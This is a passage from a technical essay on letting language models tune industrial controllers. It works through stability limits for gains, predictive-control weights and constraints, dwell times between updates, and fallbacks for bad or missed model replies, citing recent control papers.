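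**Returning to a fixed default** prevents the model from setting the value, but the model's output still determines when the change happens, which can be enough to cause damage. If the default for the mass on the rail were 1, a single unreadable reply while the mass rests at −1 would cause the same collision as before. With a default of 0 and a gain of 1, the mass would peak at about 0.73. The move to a default therefore needs the same scrutiny as any other setpoint change.

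**Stopping** means that a single bad reply from the model shuts down the plant. At the earlier rate of one bad reply every three and a half days, the plant would stop twice a week. That might be tolerable for a hot-water tank, but a freezer that stops will thaw.

A reasonable design would reject the reply, retry once or twice, hold the old value for a limited time, then move gradually to a default and call a person. The model could still trigger each stage, so the proof of premise 3 has to cover all of them.

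In *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a stricter arrangement on a simulated room, where the model chooses among five levels of heating and cooling. Expert rules compute the right action at every step. If the model's choice differs, a second model writes a hint and the first tries again. If they still differ when the retries run out, the code applies the rules' action.

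As written, this algorithm only executes the expert's action. It would pass the substitution test with any generator, provided that the calls finish in time, but the model then only adds delay to the control of the room. The model's accuracy figures measure how well it imitates the rules. In a comparison on 1,500 samples, a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed with the rules 96.7% of the time, with an average of 0.38 retries per step and in 3.84 seconds. GPT-4o agreed 93.1% of the time with 0.16 retries, and DeepSeek-V3 98.5% with 0.09. Wang and colleagues also report that the temperature curves differed between models. That couldn't happen if the final step had always applied the expert's action, so those runs presumably left that step out.

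Most plants have no such rules for choosing good parameters. A plant that had them would not need the supervisor, except perhaps to turn new instructions into rules, which Wang and colleagues describe as a longer-term aim. A validator for a real supervisor usually has to check whether a setting is acceptable without a known best setting to compare it with.

### Repeatable answers and correct ones

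Developers often set a model's *temperature* to zero, which makes the software always take the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. This method is called *greedy decoding*. In principle, the same prompt then gets the same reply every time.

In practice, a model may not give the same reply to the same input, especially on a shared server. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can matter. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server processes requests from many customers in groups, and the size of the group can change the order in which it adds numbers. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply may then differ too. Running the model on the plant's own computer, with fixed software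 and one request at a time, avoids most of this variation. A hosted model can also change when its provider updates it.

Repeatability is useful for testing because an engineer can replay a failure, but it doesn't make the answers any better, since a program that always returns 65 is also repeatable. A repeatable error can be worse than a random one, because it comes back whenever the same conditions do, while a random error may disappear at the next update. Getting the same answer to the same prompt also doesn't show much about how the model will answer a slightly different prompt, such as one in which the thermometer reads 59.8 instead of 59.9. When Wang and colleagues renamed the unit of heating power from Q to F, their model agreed with the rules less often, although it still kept the temperature in range 95% of the time.

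A simulation published in December 2025 used a language model to control an oven by following a rule in plain English. The oven was a simple thermal process with an on-off heater and a target of 150 ± 10 °C. The model was supposed to switch the heater on at the lower limit, switch it off at the upper limit, and otherwise repeat its last action. At each step, a Llama model on a desktop computer received the temperature and its previous action, and had to return a single token, 0 or 1, by greedy decoding. If it returned anything else, the program repeated the prompt a few times and then fell back on a conventional implementation of the same rule, which also served as the baseline.

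The model matched the baseline at every step of the main run, and both switched the heater 20 times. Control stayed regular over 1,000 steps, and noise on the thermometer raised the count only to 21. The researchers then removed the instruction to repeat the last action and told the model to switch at 150 °C. The heater switched 58 times, but the oven spent 92% of the time within 10 degrees of the target, up from 70%. A conventional thermostat with no memory of its last action would also switch more often, so the extra switching is mostly due to the rule, though the result does suggest that the model followed whichever rule it received.

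The evidence is limited because the main comparison is a single run of a simple simulation, and the write-up reports no disagreements in one place and a few in another. The model also drove the heater directly instead of supervising a controller. The retry procedure would seldom have helped, because greedy decoding on an unchanged prompt normally produces the same invalid reply. Rosenthal's system enables step-by-step reasoning for a revision, and Wang and colleagues add a hint, so the second attempt can differ from the first.

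The oven's output format was about as strict as possible, allowing only two outputs. But a model that always output 1 would still have taken the oven past its upper limit, much as leaving the defrost command on too long spoils food.

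## Which parameter settings are safe to allow

Premise 3 covers every permitted sequence of settings, including a single setting that never changes. The premise therefore fails if any permitted setting, left unchanged, can drive the plant out of its safe set. Each setting must at least give *stability*, which means that the plant returns to its resting point after a small disturbance.

### Finding the stable gains

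Suppose water flows through three stirred tanks in a row. A heater warms the first tank, a thermometer sits in the last, and a PI controller (a PID controller without the derivative term) connects the two. Each tank follows the one before it with a lag of one minute. If x₁, x₂ and y are the three temperatures, counted from their resting values, and u is the heater power in matching units, then

x₁' = u − x₁,  x₂' = x₁ − x₂,  y' = x₂ − y

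Engineers write this plant as 1/(s+1)³. To test the loop, they look for motions that grow or shrink like e^(λt). Each tank contributes a factor of λ + 1 and the controller closes the loop, so λ has to satisfy

λ(λ + 1)³ + Kp·λ + Ki = 0

Multiplying this out gives λ⁴ + 3λ³ + 3λ² + (1 + Kp)λ + Ki = 0. This equation has four solutions, some of which may be complex. Each solution corresponds to a motion that dies out if its real part is negative and grows if its real part is positive. The loop is stable if all four real parts are negative.

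The Routh test, which dates from the 1870s, answers this question from the coefficients alone. For λ⁴ + aλ³ + bλ² + cλ + d, all the coefficients must be positive, and abc must exceed c² + a²d. For the tanks, the second condition is 9(1 + Kp) > (1 + Kp)² + 9Ki. Rearranged, and with Kp at least zero, the two conditions become

0 < Ki < (1 + Kp)(8 − Kp)/9

As Ki approaches zero, the limit on Kp approaches 8, the gain at which the loop in Åström and Murray's example became unstable.

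### Two good ranges and a bad pair

If the schema allows Kp from 0 to 7 and Ki from 0 to 2, it accepts the pair (7, 2), which makes the loop unstable. The loop is stable when Kp is 7 and Ki is 0.5, and also when Kp is 3.5 and Ki is 2, because the limit on Ki is 2.25 at that Kp. But when Kp is 7, the limit on Ki drops to 0.89.

With that pair, the water temperature oscillates with a period of just under four minutes, and the swings double in size about every 12 minutes. The swings stop growing once the heater reaches its limits, but they continue. In a plant that is unstable without control, such as some chemical reactors, they might keep growing.

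The schema allows a rectangle of Kp and Ki values, and about 14% of it is unstable. The unstable pairs lie in two corners, where Ki is high and Kp is either very high or very low. The bottom edge is also a poor choice, because a Ki of zero removes the integral action.

The simplest repair is to allow a smaller rectangle of settings. The limit on Ki is lowest at the two ends of the Kp range, where it is 8/9, so a schema with Kp from 0 to 7 and Ki above 0 and up to 0.88 contains only stable pairs. It excludes about half of the stable pairs that the old schema allowed, though many of those would have made the water oscillate badly. The worse problem is that it still allows pairs that are barely stable. At Kp = 7 and Ki = 0.88, the loop becomes unstable if the tanks respond 0.2% more strongly to the heater than the engineer assumed.

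A useful box therefore needs a *stability margin*, which is room for the plant to differ from its model. The *gain margin* is the factor by which the plant's response can grow before the loop becomes unstable. For a gain margin of at least 2, the loop must remain stable when both gains are doubled, which gives

Ki < (1 + 2Kp)(4 − Kp)/9

The largest Kp is now below 4. One box that satisfies this rule has Kp from 0 to 3.5 and Ki up to 0.44.

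This box excludes some settings that an engineer would want. The pair (1.2, 0.6) has a gain margin of 3.6, but its Ki is too high for the box. After a lasting disturbance of one unit, such as colder water at the inlet, the accumulated error is 1/Ki (Åström and Hägglund, 2020, *PID Control*). That is 1.7 for the excluded pair and at least 2.3 for any pair in the box. A box with Kp from 1 to 2.5 and Ki up to 0.99 would include the excluded pair, but it would leave out every setting with Kp below 1, and those might be better if the thermometer is noisy.

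A joint check on the pair avoids this trade-off:

```
Kp >= 0 and Ki > 0 and 9*Ki < (1 + 2*Kp)*(4 - Kp)
```

This line accepts exactly the pairs that have the required margin. It has to run as ordinary code outside the schema, but it is no harder to run than a range check.

Checking only the ends of a range works for the tanks because their stable region is convex, so any setting between two stable settings is also stable. This is not true of every plant. *From Stabilizing Regions to Certified Controllers* (Gülgönül, 2026) reproduces a benchmark in which the loop can be stable only if Kp is between −1.870 and −1.556 or between 0.316 and 0.533, whatever the other two gains are. A designer who found that −1.7 and 0.4 could both work and allowed everything in between would mostly have allowed unstable controllers.

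### Training a model to respect the limits

A developer could train the model to choose good gains instead of checking the gains it chooses. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* does this with a small language model of 0.6 billion parameters. During training, the framework applies the Routh test to all three gains together and gives any unstable set the lowest score, however well it does otherwise. On 200 simulated test plants, this training raised the share of first answers that met the performance criteria from 86.5% to 94.0%. The criteria include overshoot and settling, so an answer can fail them without being unstable. A simulation still had to catch the failures, which were about one answer in 17.

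The gap can be much wider on unfamiliar plants. *LMI-Net* (2026) compares two neural networks that choose feedback gains. One was only penalised during training for breaking a stability condition. On plants more unstable than those in its training data, 56.7% of its answers produced an unstable loop. The other network adjusts each answer towards the condition before releasing it, and with 1,000 rounds of adjustment it produced no unstable loops. After 4,000 rounds, 3.4% of its answers still broke the formal condition, so a final yes-or-no check of that condition would still be useful. Neither network is a language model, but the comparison favours enforcing a limit over training a model to respect it.

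### One proof for many plants

The Routh calculation assumes a linear plant with known coefficients. Real plants are uncertain and usually somewhat nonlinear, so engineers look for a proof that covers a whole family of plants. The usual tool is a *Lyapunov function*, a number V that measures how far the plant is from rest, much as energy does for a swinging pendulum. If V falls whenever the plant is away from rest, the plant must settle. This also limits how far the plant can stray on the way, because V never rises above its starting value. Stability alone doesn't set such a limit, which is why the mass on the rail could hit a wall under a stable controller.

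A common choice for V is a weighted sum of squares and products of the deviations, V = zᵀPz, where z lists the deviations and the matrix P holds the weights. If the closed loop follows z' = Az, then V always falls when

PA + AᵀP is negative definite

With this condition, checking the corners of a box of gains is enough to certify the whole box. For the tanks, A depends linearly on Kp and Ki, so the matrix for any pair inside the box is a weighted average of the matrices at the four corners. The rate at which V changes is then the same weighted average of the rates at the corners. If one P makes all four rates negative, it makes the rate negative for every pair in the box. The same P must work at all four corners, because separate proofs that use a different P at each corner don't cover the interior.

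The same method handles an uncertain plant. *Exact PID and PI Gain Regions for Uncertain Non-Affine MIMO Systems* (Zhao, 2026) studies plants in which the input drives an acceleration. An engineer needs only three bounds, not the plant's equations: how strongly position and velocity can each affect the acceleration, and the least effect the input can have. For a plant with one controlled variable, the search for a shared P reduces to four corner cases, which combine the extremes of the first two bounds, plus an equation that covers every input effect above the minimum.

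For a simpler class of plants, with at least two controlled variables whose rate of change responds directly to the input, Zhao finds all the PI gains that work:

ki + L·kp < b·kp²

Here L limits how strongly the plant's own state can drive it, and b is the least effect of the input. Both gains must be positive. Like the condition for the tanks, this one limits the gains jointly, but it has a different shape. If L and b are both 1, a kp of 2 allows any ki below 2, while a kp of 1 allows none. A higher kp only helps here, because these plants have no chain of lags to make a strong response arrive too late.

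A setting can fail such a test and still be safe. Zhao also constructs a family of linear plants for which some gains work on every plant, although no single P proves it. Code that requires a shared P will therefore reject some good settings, which reduces performance but doesn't compromise safety.

### When the certificate expires

A certificate holds only for the plants that it describes, and a real plant can leave that description while its gains stay the same. For example, suppose the flow through the three tanks drops by half. The water spends twice as long in each tank, so each lag doubles. The same heater power also warms the smaller flow twice as much. If φ is the flow as a fraction of its original value, the limit becomes

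Ki < (φ + Kp)(8φ − Kp)/9

At half flow, the limit for a Kp of 1.2 is 0.53, so the well-tuned pair (1.2, 0.6) becomes unstable. The corners of the cautious box also become unstable, because their limit drops to 0.22. A gain margin of 2 wasn't enough because it allowed for a stronger response but not for one that was also slower.

Added delay can also make the loop unstable, for example when someone moves the thermometer down the outlet pipe and its readings arrive late. With the pair (1.2, 0.6), the loop stays stable for up to about 85 seconds of added delay, but at the corner (3.5, 0.44) the limit is only about 25 seconds, despite a gain margin of 2. For a plant with a single lag, Gülgönül finds that the whole region of stable PI gains shrinks as the delay grows. Engineers therefore usually also require a minimum *phase margin*, which is the extra phase lag the loop can take before it becomes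 unstable. In *Closed-Form PI and PID Tuning of All-Pole Plants up to Third Order* (2026), Gülgönül shows that a loop whose output rises to each new setpoint without ever falling back has a phase margin of at least 60° and a gain margin of at least 2. His formula for three equal lags gives a Kp of 0.69, a Ki of 0.32 and a small derivative gain.

Wear is slower but has similar effects. With L and b equal to 1, the gains kp = 2 and ki = 1 satisfy Zhao's condition, since 3 is less than 4. If a worn actuator loses 30% of its effect, b falls to 0.7 and the right-hand side to 2.8, so the certificate no longer guarantees stability, though the particular plant may still be stable. Equipment that differs from its description is not rare. Åström and Hägglund report that, in the experience of Entech, a consulting firm for the paper industry, only about half of the control loops in mills worked well,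 and valves and actuators were the main cause in 30% of the bad cases.

For the tanks, the designer can certify the gains at the lowest expected flow, since the limit on Ki only rises with φ. The checking code could also read a flow meter and compute the current limit, which would allow better settings at full flow but make the check depend on another sensor. In either case, the code must include the conditions under which its certificate applies and recheck the gains in force when those conditions change, even if the model has sent nothing new.

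### What each kind of parameter hands over

Du and Chan name preserved inner-loop stability as the guarantee that survives when a language model sets the parameter vector θ. The tanks show that this depends on the admissible set, because the pair (7, 2) destabilises the inner loop without the model ever touching the heater. The kinds of parameter also differ in how much a bad value can do. From least power to most, a reasonable order is:

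| Parameter | What a bad value can do | What still protects the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | Hold the plant at a poor operating point | The loop's stability, if the plant is close to linear |
| MPC cost weights | Make control sluggish, or unstable on some plants | Hard constraints, while some plan can satisfy them |
| PID gains | Make the loop oscillate ever more widely | Actuator limits |
| Mode | Switch off the feedback | Whatever the new mode includes |
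| Constraint limits | Redefine what the controller treats as acceptable | Protection outside the controller |

Setpoints rank lowest because changing one in a linear loop only shifts the value the loop returns to. In a nonlinear plant, it can also change the dynamics, much as the lower flow did. Modes rank high because a single mode change can replace the whole control law. The intruder at the Israeli food plant stopped the controllers from moving the valves just by switching to manual mode. This ranking assumes that each parameter has an allowed range of ordinary width. A Ki limited to 0.40–0.44 gives a model less influence than a setpoint that can range from 0 to 100 °C.

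Constraint limits are the least safe settings to let a model change, because the other protections rely on them. A model that can raise the maximum temperature can let the system run hotter without breaking the limit. The same problem applies to alarm thresholds and the parameters of any safety filter.

### Weights and limits in predictive control

An MPC controller makes the difference between weights and limits easy to see. Suppose it plans one step ahead for a tank whose next temperature will be T = 55 + 20u, where the heater power u lies between 0 and 1. The setpoint is 70 °C, but there is a hard limit of 65 °C. The controller minimises

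(T − 70)² + ρu²  subject to T ≤ 65

The weight ρ penalises heater use. If ρ is zero, the controller would heat the water to 70 °C, but the temperature limit stops it at 65 °C. If ρ is 400, it chooses 62.5 °C, and if ρ is very large, it leaves the heater off and the water at 55 °C. No value of ρ gets the water past 65 °C, because ρ affects only which permitted plan the controller chooses. However, if the model raises the limit to 75 °C and ρ is zero, the controller heats the water to 70 °C.

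In *LLM-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop MPC*, Pershing, Stone and colleagues let a language model change both kinds of parameter on real hardware, a small rig with two heaters and two temperature sensors. An operator typed requests in ordinary language, and the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 turned them into new MPC settings, which took effect only after the operator approved them. When the operator complained that one heater was jumping around, the model raised the penalty on heater movement from 0 to 10 and later to 20. The heater ran more smoothly, but the temperatures took nearly 400 seconds to approach their setpoint.

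In another run, the operator asked for a temperature between 38 and 42 °C and a heater level between 20% and 70%. The heater stayed within its limits, but the temperature briefly went above 42 °C. The software treated the heater range as a hard constraint and the temperature band as a *soft* one, which the controller may cross but incurs a penalty for crossing. A weight sets the size of that penalty, so weights and soft limits can't be treated as separate settings. A model that can lower the weight can make the limit almost meaningless without changing its number.

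Letting the model only tighten limits is safer than letting it loosen them, but tightening can still do harm. For example, raising the minimum heater level from zero to 20% tightens a limit, but it forces the controller to keep heating even when the water is already too hot.

Even hard constraints protect the plant only while the controller can find a plan that satisfies them. Take a plant whose deviation x doubles at every step unless the controller pushes back, so the next deviation is 2x + u. The push u must stay between −5 and 5, and x must stay between −10 and 10. The controller looks one step ahead and minimises

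(2x + u)² + r·u²

Away from the limits, the best u multiplies x by 2r/(1 + r) at each step. With r at 0.5, a deviation of 3 shrinks to 2, then 1.3, and so on. With r at 2, it grows to 4, 5.3, 7.1 and 9.5. All these steps obey both constraints. From 9.5, however, even the strongest permitted push leaves x at about 14, so the controller has no permitted plan left. The change of weight caused this without altering the limits.

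The standard remedy has two parts. One is a *terminal constraint*, which requires every plan to end in a region where the plant can stay. Here the region is −5 to 5, because a push of 5 is just enough to hold a deviation of 5. With this constraint, the controller always has a permitted plan at the next step. This property, called *recursive feasibility*, holds for every value of r. But the plant may still not recover. With r at 2, x climbs from 3 to 5 and stays there, within its limits but far from its target.

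The second part is a *terminal cost*, a penalty on the state where a plan ends, and it does depend on the weights. Every state in the terminal region except the target must have a permitted input whose cost, plus the terminal cost of the state it leads to, is less than the terminal cost of the current state. The cost of the best plan then falls at every step and serves as a Lyapunov function. *MM-LMPC* (2026) follows this pattern to prove recursive feasibility and stability for a predictive controller that learns from repeated runs.

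In the example, the term (2x + u)² is the terminal cost, so the terminal cost of the present state is x². Where the permitted push is strong enough, the lowest total an input can achieve is 4r/(1 + r) times x². With r at 0.25 that is 0.8x², which is below x², and the proof works once the designers narrow the terminal region to between −4 and 4. They have to narrow it because at a deviation of 5 the strongest permitted push can only hold the plant where it is, so no permitted input meets the proof's condition there. With r at 0.5 the total is at least 1.33x², so the proof fails however narrow the region is, although the loop is still stable near its target. With r at 2 the loop itself is unstable. A supervisor that raises r because an operator wants gentler control can therefore lose the stability guarantee before the loop becomes unstable, and the plant's behaviour may not reveal that the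 guarantee is gone.

The designers can recompute the terminal cost for each new set of weights. Or they can let the model choose from a short list of weight sets, similar to the fixed pool in *LanguageMPC*, and prove stability for each set in advance.

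## What slow updates prevent and what they do not

The checks described so far test each setting as if it were permanent. But a supervisor changes settings, and the changes can destabilise a plant that would be stable under any one of them alone.

### Two stable gains, one unstable sequence

In the earlier example of the mass on the rail, with time in seconds and the setpoint fixed at 0, let the supervisor set the gain k to either 1 or 4. If k stays at either value, the mass swings around 0 until friction brings it to rest. But the supervisor could choose 4 whenever the mass moves towards the centre and 1 whenever it moves away. If the mass then starts at rest 0.1 from the centre and there is no friction, the stronger pull brings it to the centre at a speed of 0.2. With k back at 1, that speed carries it 0.2 out on the other side, so each half swing doubles its distance from the centre.

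Friction reduces the growth by about a fifth, so the distance grows by a factor of 1.59 every half swing, which lasts 2.3 seconds. The mass hits a wall on its seventh half swing, about 16 seconds after the start, even though the setpoint hasn't moved and both gains were admissible.

The supervisor doesn't need to observe the mass to do this. If it switches the gain between 4 and 1 every second, the swing grows by a factor of about 1.5 every two seconds from almost any starting state. A model that keeps switching between two reasonable gains could produce this pattern by accident.

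Testing each constant setting more carefully would not rule out instability caused by changing the settings. In *Analysis of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Plants*, Shamma and Athans give an example with two variables in which the eigenvalues λ, which determine stability when the settings are constant, never change and always have negative real parts, yet the state grows without limit. They explain that a stable system can amplify a deviation for a while before the deviation dies away, and badly timed changes in the settings can keep it growing.

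If all the settings share a Lyapunov function, switching between them cannot make the swing grow, however fast the settings change, because the function decreases under every setting. The mass with gains of 1 and 4 has no such function, since alternating between those gains can make its swing grow. A box of gains certified with one matrix P therefore needs no minimum time between changes, but a list of gains that engineers have tested one at a time may need one.

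### How long to wait

For the mass, the necessary wait follows from its energy:

E = ½x'² + ½k(x − r)²

Raising k from 1 to 4 multiplies E by at most four, and by exactly four if the mass is at the end of a swing. Lowering k never increases E. Between changes, friction reduces E roughly in proportion to e^(−0.2t), so it takes about 7 seconds to undo a fourfold rise. The supervisor has to lower k before it can raise it again, so waiting 3.5 seconds between changes gives friction just about enough time to offset each rise. With updates 60 seconds apart, friction cuts the energy by a factor of about 160,000 between changes, far more than is needed to offset a fourfold rise.

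Control engineers call the minimum time between changes the *dwell time*. It was already known in the 1990s that a long enough dwell time keeps a family of stable linear systems stable under switching. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that the changes only have to be slow on average. In any period of length T, the number of changes N must satisfy

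N ≤ N₀ + T/τ

where τ is the *average dwell time* and N₀, the *chatter bound*, allows for occasional bursts. If τ is large enough, the system is stable for every N₀.

The theorem requires the set of system matrices to be closed and bounded, and a single minimum rate at which the plant settles under all of the settings. The joint check for the three tanks fails the second condition because it accepts any Ki above zero, and when Ki is small the slowest motion decays at a rate of only about Ki/(1 + Kp) per minute. With Kp at 1 and Ki at 0.01, that motion takes 200 minutes to shrink by 63%, and a smaller Ki makes it slower. The designer has to set a positive minimum for Ki before the theorem applies.

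Bursts of changes are a bigger problem for the safety argument. If the code allows one change a minute on average, with a chatter bound of 14, the supervisor may make 14 changes in 16 seconds, just enough to drive the mass from 0.1 to the wall. The theorem remains true because the swing would eventually die away on a rail without walls. But premise 3 is about what happens before then, so a fixed dwell time is the better rule for this plant.

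A designer can't assume that a waiting time guaranteeing stability as a fixed dwell time also guarantees it as an average dwell time. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2025) gives a counterexample.

The checking code has to enforce the wait between updates, because the model may not be slow enough on its own. A model that answers within a second could alternate the gain of the mass every second. Du and Chan also allow events in the plant to trigger calls at irregular times, so a fault that sets off several alarms could trigger several calls in a row.

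For nonlinear plants, Hespanha and Morse's result requires an energy-like function for each setting, with a fixed limit on how far any two of these functions can differ. They note this requirement may exclude some systems. They also point out that a dwell time can do harm, because the state of a nonlinear plant under the wrong controller may grow without bound before the dwell time ends. The dwell time should therefore restrict the model's updates but not emergency interventions.

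Their own supervisor is ordinary code and uses *hysteresis* instead of a timer. It keeps a running score of how well each candidate model of the plant has predicted recent measurements and changes controllers only when another candidate's score is better by a fixed percentage. They prove that the changes are then slow on average, even with noisy measurements. A designer could apply the same rule to a language model's choice of controller, as long as code computes the scores.

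### Setpoint changes in step with the swing

If k stays at 1, changing the setpoint can't make the loop unstable, but well-timed changes can still build up a large swing. When the setpoint moves from −1 to 1, the mass peaks near 2.46. If the supervisor moves the setpoint back to −1 at that moment, the mass starts 3.46 units from its target and swings to −3.52. Moving the setpoint to 1 again at that point takes the mass to 4.30.

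On a rail without walls, the peaks would approach

(1 + q)/(1 − q) ≈ 6.4

where q, about 0.73, is the exponential factor in the overshoot formula. This is also the worst case. No sequence of setpoints between −1 and 1, however timed, can push a mass that starts at rest in that range any further.

One repair suggested earlier limits the setpoint to between −0.97 and 0.97, which keeps the mass off the walls during a single move. It doesn't work if the setpoint can change in mid-swing, because a second change at the first peak would send the mass towards −3.4. If changes are at least 60 seconds apart, the leftover swing is only about 0.005 when the next move starts and the mass peaks at about 2.39, so the repair works. Without any wait, the designers would have to limit the setpoint to about ±0.37. The wait therefore makes the usable range more than two and a half times as wide.

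### Gains that change gradually

Code can also make the changes gradual, as Rosenthal's rate limiter does for purity targets. For linear systems whose settings change continuously, Shamma and Athans give an explicit speed limit. Suppose that under every constant setting, the state at time t is at most m·e^(−λt) times its starting size. Here λ is a settling rate common to all the settings, and m allows for the temporary amplification. If the system matrix changes no faster than

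λ²/(4m ln m)

per second, the state never exceeds m times its starting size. With a somewhat lower speed limit, it also dies away. If m is 1, there is no amplification and the settings may change at any speed.

For the mass, λ is 0.1 and m is about 2, which gives a limit of 0.0018 per second. At that rate, k takes about 28 minutes to go from 1 to 4. The energy argument is far less strict, allowing k to rise by almost 20% a second and reach 4 in about 7 seconds. Shamma and Athans acknowledge that their limit can be conservative, because it guards against amplification phases that may never line up. The limit also excludes jumps, and a supervisor's gains jump at every update, so the theorem applies only if code turns each jump into a ramp.

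These results come from work on *gain scheduling*, in which a controller's gains follow a measured condition such as an aircraft's speed. Engineers had used the method successfully in jet engines, submarines and aircraft, but mostly had to rely on simulation to show that the complete system worked. Shamma and Athans (1991) warn in *Guaranteed Properties of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-varying Plants* that a controller can perform excellently at every fixed operating point and still be unstable when the conditions vary. They extend the slow-change result to plants with uncertain dynamics, such as unmodelled delays. If the design tolerates the uncertainty at every fixed point, with a common settling rate, it still does so when the conditions change slowly enough.

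The lecture slides *Gain Scheduling*, by Bernhardsson and Åström, reproduce an example from Shamma and Athans that closely resembles the mass. The plant has the same friction coefficient, 0.2, and a natural stiffness that can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. The controller adapts to the stiffness so that the response to a new setpoint is the same for every constant value. But when the stiffness varies as 1 + 0.5 cos(2t), the loop becomes unstable. A dwell time on the supervisor's updates would not prevent this, because the plant itself is changing.

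Shamma and Athans also warn that the way a controller stores its internal state matters once its gains change. The integral term of a PI controller is a simple example. Suppose the hot-water tank is steady at its 60 °C setpoint, with the heater at 40% and a Ki of 0.5. If the controller stores the accumulated error and multiplies it by Ki, the stored number is 80. Doubling Ki then immediately doubles the heater power to 80%, even though the water is already at the right temperature. If the controller instead multiplies each new error by Ki before adding it to the total, the stored number is 40 and the heater power doesn't jump.

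The two versions behave identically as long as Ki is constant, so tests with fixed gains wouldn't reveal the difference. Only the second version keeps the same resting state when Ki changes, and the argument from a shared Lyapunov function depends on this.

### The model's error as a disturbance

Du and Chan's stability template treats the model's error δ as a disturbance to the inner loop. It assumes that the actuator signal changes at most in proportion to the settings, which is called a *Lipschitz bound*:

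‖Δu‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

It also assumes input-to-state stability, which means the plant's deviation is at most the sum of two terms. One depends on where the plant started and fades with time, and the other, γ(d), depends on the largest disturbance d so far.

The template works well for the mass's setpoint. When k is 1, a setpoint error of 0.1 changes the push by 0.1, so L is 1, and γ multiplies the disturbance by 6.4. Errors of up to 0.1 can therefore move the mass by at most 0.64 in the long run, regardless of when they occur.

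Du and Chan's bound works less well for gains. An error of δ in k changes the push by δ·(x − r), which grows with the mass's distance from its target, so no fixed L exists. The bound would hold if the mass were known to stay close to its target, but that is what the argument is supposed to prove. However, if the gain error stays below 1/6.4, or about 0.16, the disturbance it causes is too weak to sustain the deviation that produced it. When the ideal k is 1, a supervisor could therefore vary k between 0.85 and 1.15 at any speed, but a k of 4 would be an error of 3, well above the limit.

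The template also assumes that large errors are rare, and the assumption has to be quantified. A supervisor that runs every five minutes makes about 105,000 calls a year. To keep the chance of a dangerous error in a year below 1%, the probability per call must be below about one in ten million. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 31 million calls without a dangerous error, or about 300 years of operation. Running the test calls more often would help only if the test prompts resembled those the model will receive in service.

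By Du and Chan's own assessment, no current method provides the uniform bound that the template needs. A language model can be confident when it is wrong, so its output probabilities don't measure its error rate. One candidate is *conformal prediction*, which uses past cases with known answers to decide when a model is too uncertain and should defer to someone else. Its guarantee depends on new cases resembling the old ones, and the ideal setting for a supervisor to choose is often unknown even afterwards.

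A good reply to this objection is that clipping every value to the admissible set limits any model's error, as the tank's 15-degree range did. No probability is therefore needed, as long as the ideal value lies in the set.

But clipping replaces only one assumption of the template. The loop must still be input-to-state stable, and someone has to calculate γ from a plant model that may be wrong. L must exist, which rules out wide ranges of gains. The resulting bound must also fit inside the safe set, and for setpoints between −1 and 1 it does not, because the bound is 6.4 and the walls are at 2.4. Clipping also keeps the language model from choosing the ideal setting if the plant changes so much that this setting lies outside the admissible set.

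### Old data and missed calls

In Du and Chan's template, the plant's eventual deviation also grows with the time between calls. A longer wait makes a sequence of changes safer, as the dwell-time results show, but it also keeps each wrong setting in force for longer.

The age of the model's information also depends more on the time between calls than on the model's speed. If a model takes three seconds to answer and runs every five minutes, the data behind a setting are three seconds old when it takes effect and just over five minutes old when the next setting replaces it. Each missed call adds another five minutes.

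A missed call is harmless by itself, because the old setting stays in force and the inner controller keeps using fresh measurements. The danger is that the plant may change while the supervisor is unavailable. For example, when the flow through the three tanks drops by half, the gains (1.2, 0.6) make the loop unstable. The swings double about every 37 minutes, so a supervisor that runs every five minutes has time to choose lower gains, even if one or two calls fail. During a three-hour outage, the swings would grow about thirtyfold unless the heater reached its limits first.

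Du and Chan suggest treating a failed call as a lost data packet, which control theory already has models for. The simplest model assumes that losses are independent. If 1% of calls fail independently, the probability of three failures in a row is one in a million. But a cut network cable makes every call fail until someone repairs it, so a designer needs a model that allows for long outages. The Markov models that Du and Chan list can do this. The code should also limit how long a setting can stay active without being renewed.

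The signal that the plant has changed mode can also reach the controller too late. In *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, Vu and Morgansen study linear systems in which both the measurements and the switching signal are delayed. They prove that such a system is stable if the delays stay below one bound and the average dwell time stays above another. Both bounds depend on the plant, so no single update interval counts as slow for every plant.

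### A model that picks the controller

A language model can choose between complete controllers instead of setting the parameters of one. In *Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control*, Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology tried this on a simulated house. They trained four controllers by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward, in this case for comfort and low electricity cost. Every five minutes, each controller proposes a heating or cooling action. The language model receives the proposals, their estimated rewards, the indoor temperature and forecasts of prices and setpoints. It then picks either one controller or two, and if it picks two, it sets the weights for averaging their actions.

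Over ten simulated days, GPT-4.1 earned a mean daily reward of 232.7 in the mode where it picks one controller. That was 5.1% more than the 221.4 earned by PPO, the best of the four controllers on its own. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, did worse than PPO in both modes. The models averaged between 1.0 and 3.3 seconds per decision, which is short compared with five minutes.

The design doesn't limit how often the model may switch. Each call is independent, and the prompt doesn't include the previous choice, so the model can't deliberately stay with it. Failed calls also cause switches, because PPO takes over for a step if the reply and one retry are both unusable. With one set of sampling settings, all of Llama's replies in the averaging mode were valid JSON, yet the code still fell back on PPO in 8.5% of steps, or about 24 times a day. Presumably the weights broke one of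 the rules, such as the requirement that they add up to 1.

The good results provide little evidence about switching instability, because it probably can't occur in this house. The house's model (1R1C) has one thermal resistance and one heat capacity, so a single temperature describes its state. If every controller moves that temperature steadily towards the target, so does any sequence of them. The mass can swing more and more widely because it has both a position and a velocity. A heating system with a storage tank, pipes and thick walls also has several quantities that may not rise and fall together.

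On other plants, averaging can also combine two stable controllers into an unstable one. In the benchmark that Gülgönül reproduces, a PID controller can be stable with a Kp of −1.7 or 0.4. Averaging the outputs of two such controllers, one with each Kp, with equal weights gives an effective Kp of −0.65, which is unstable whatever the other gains are.

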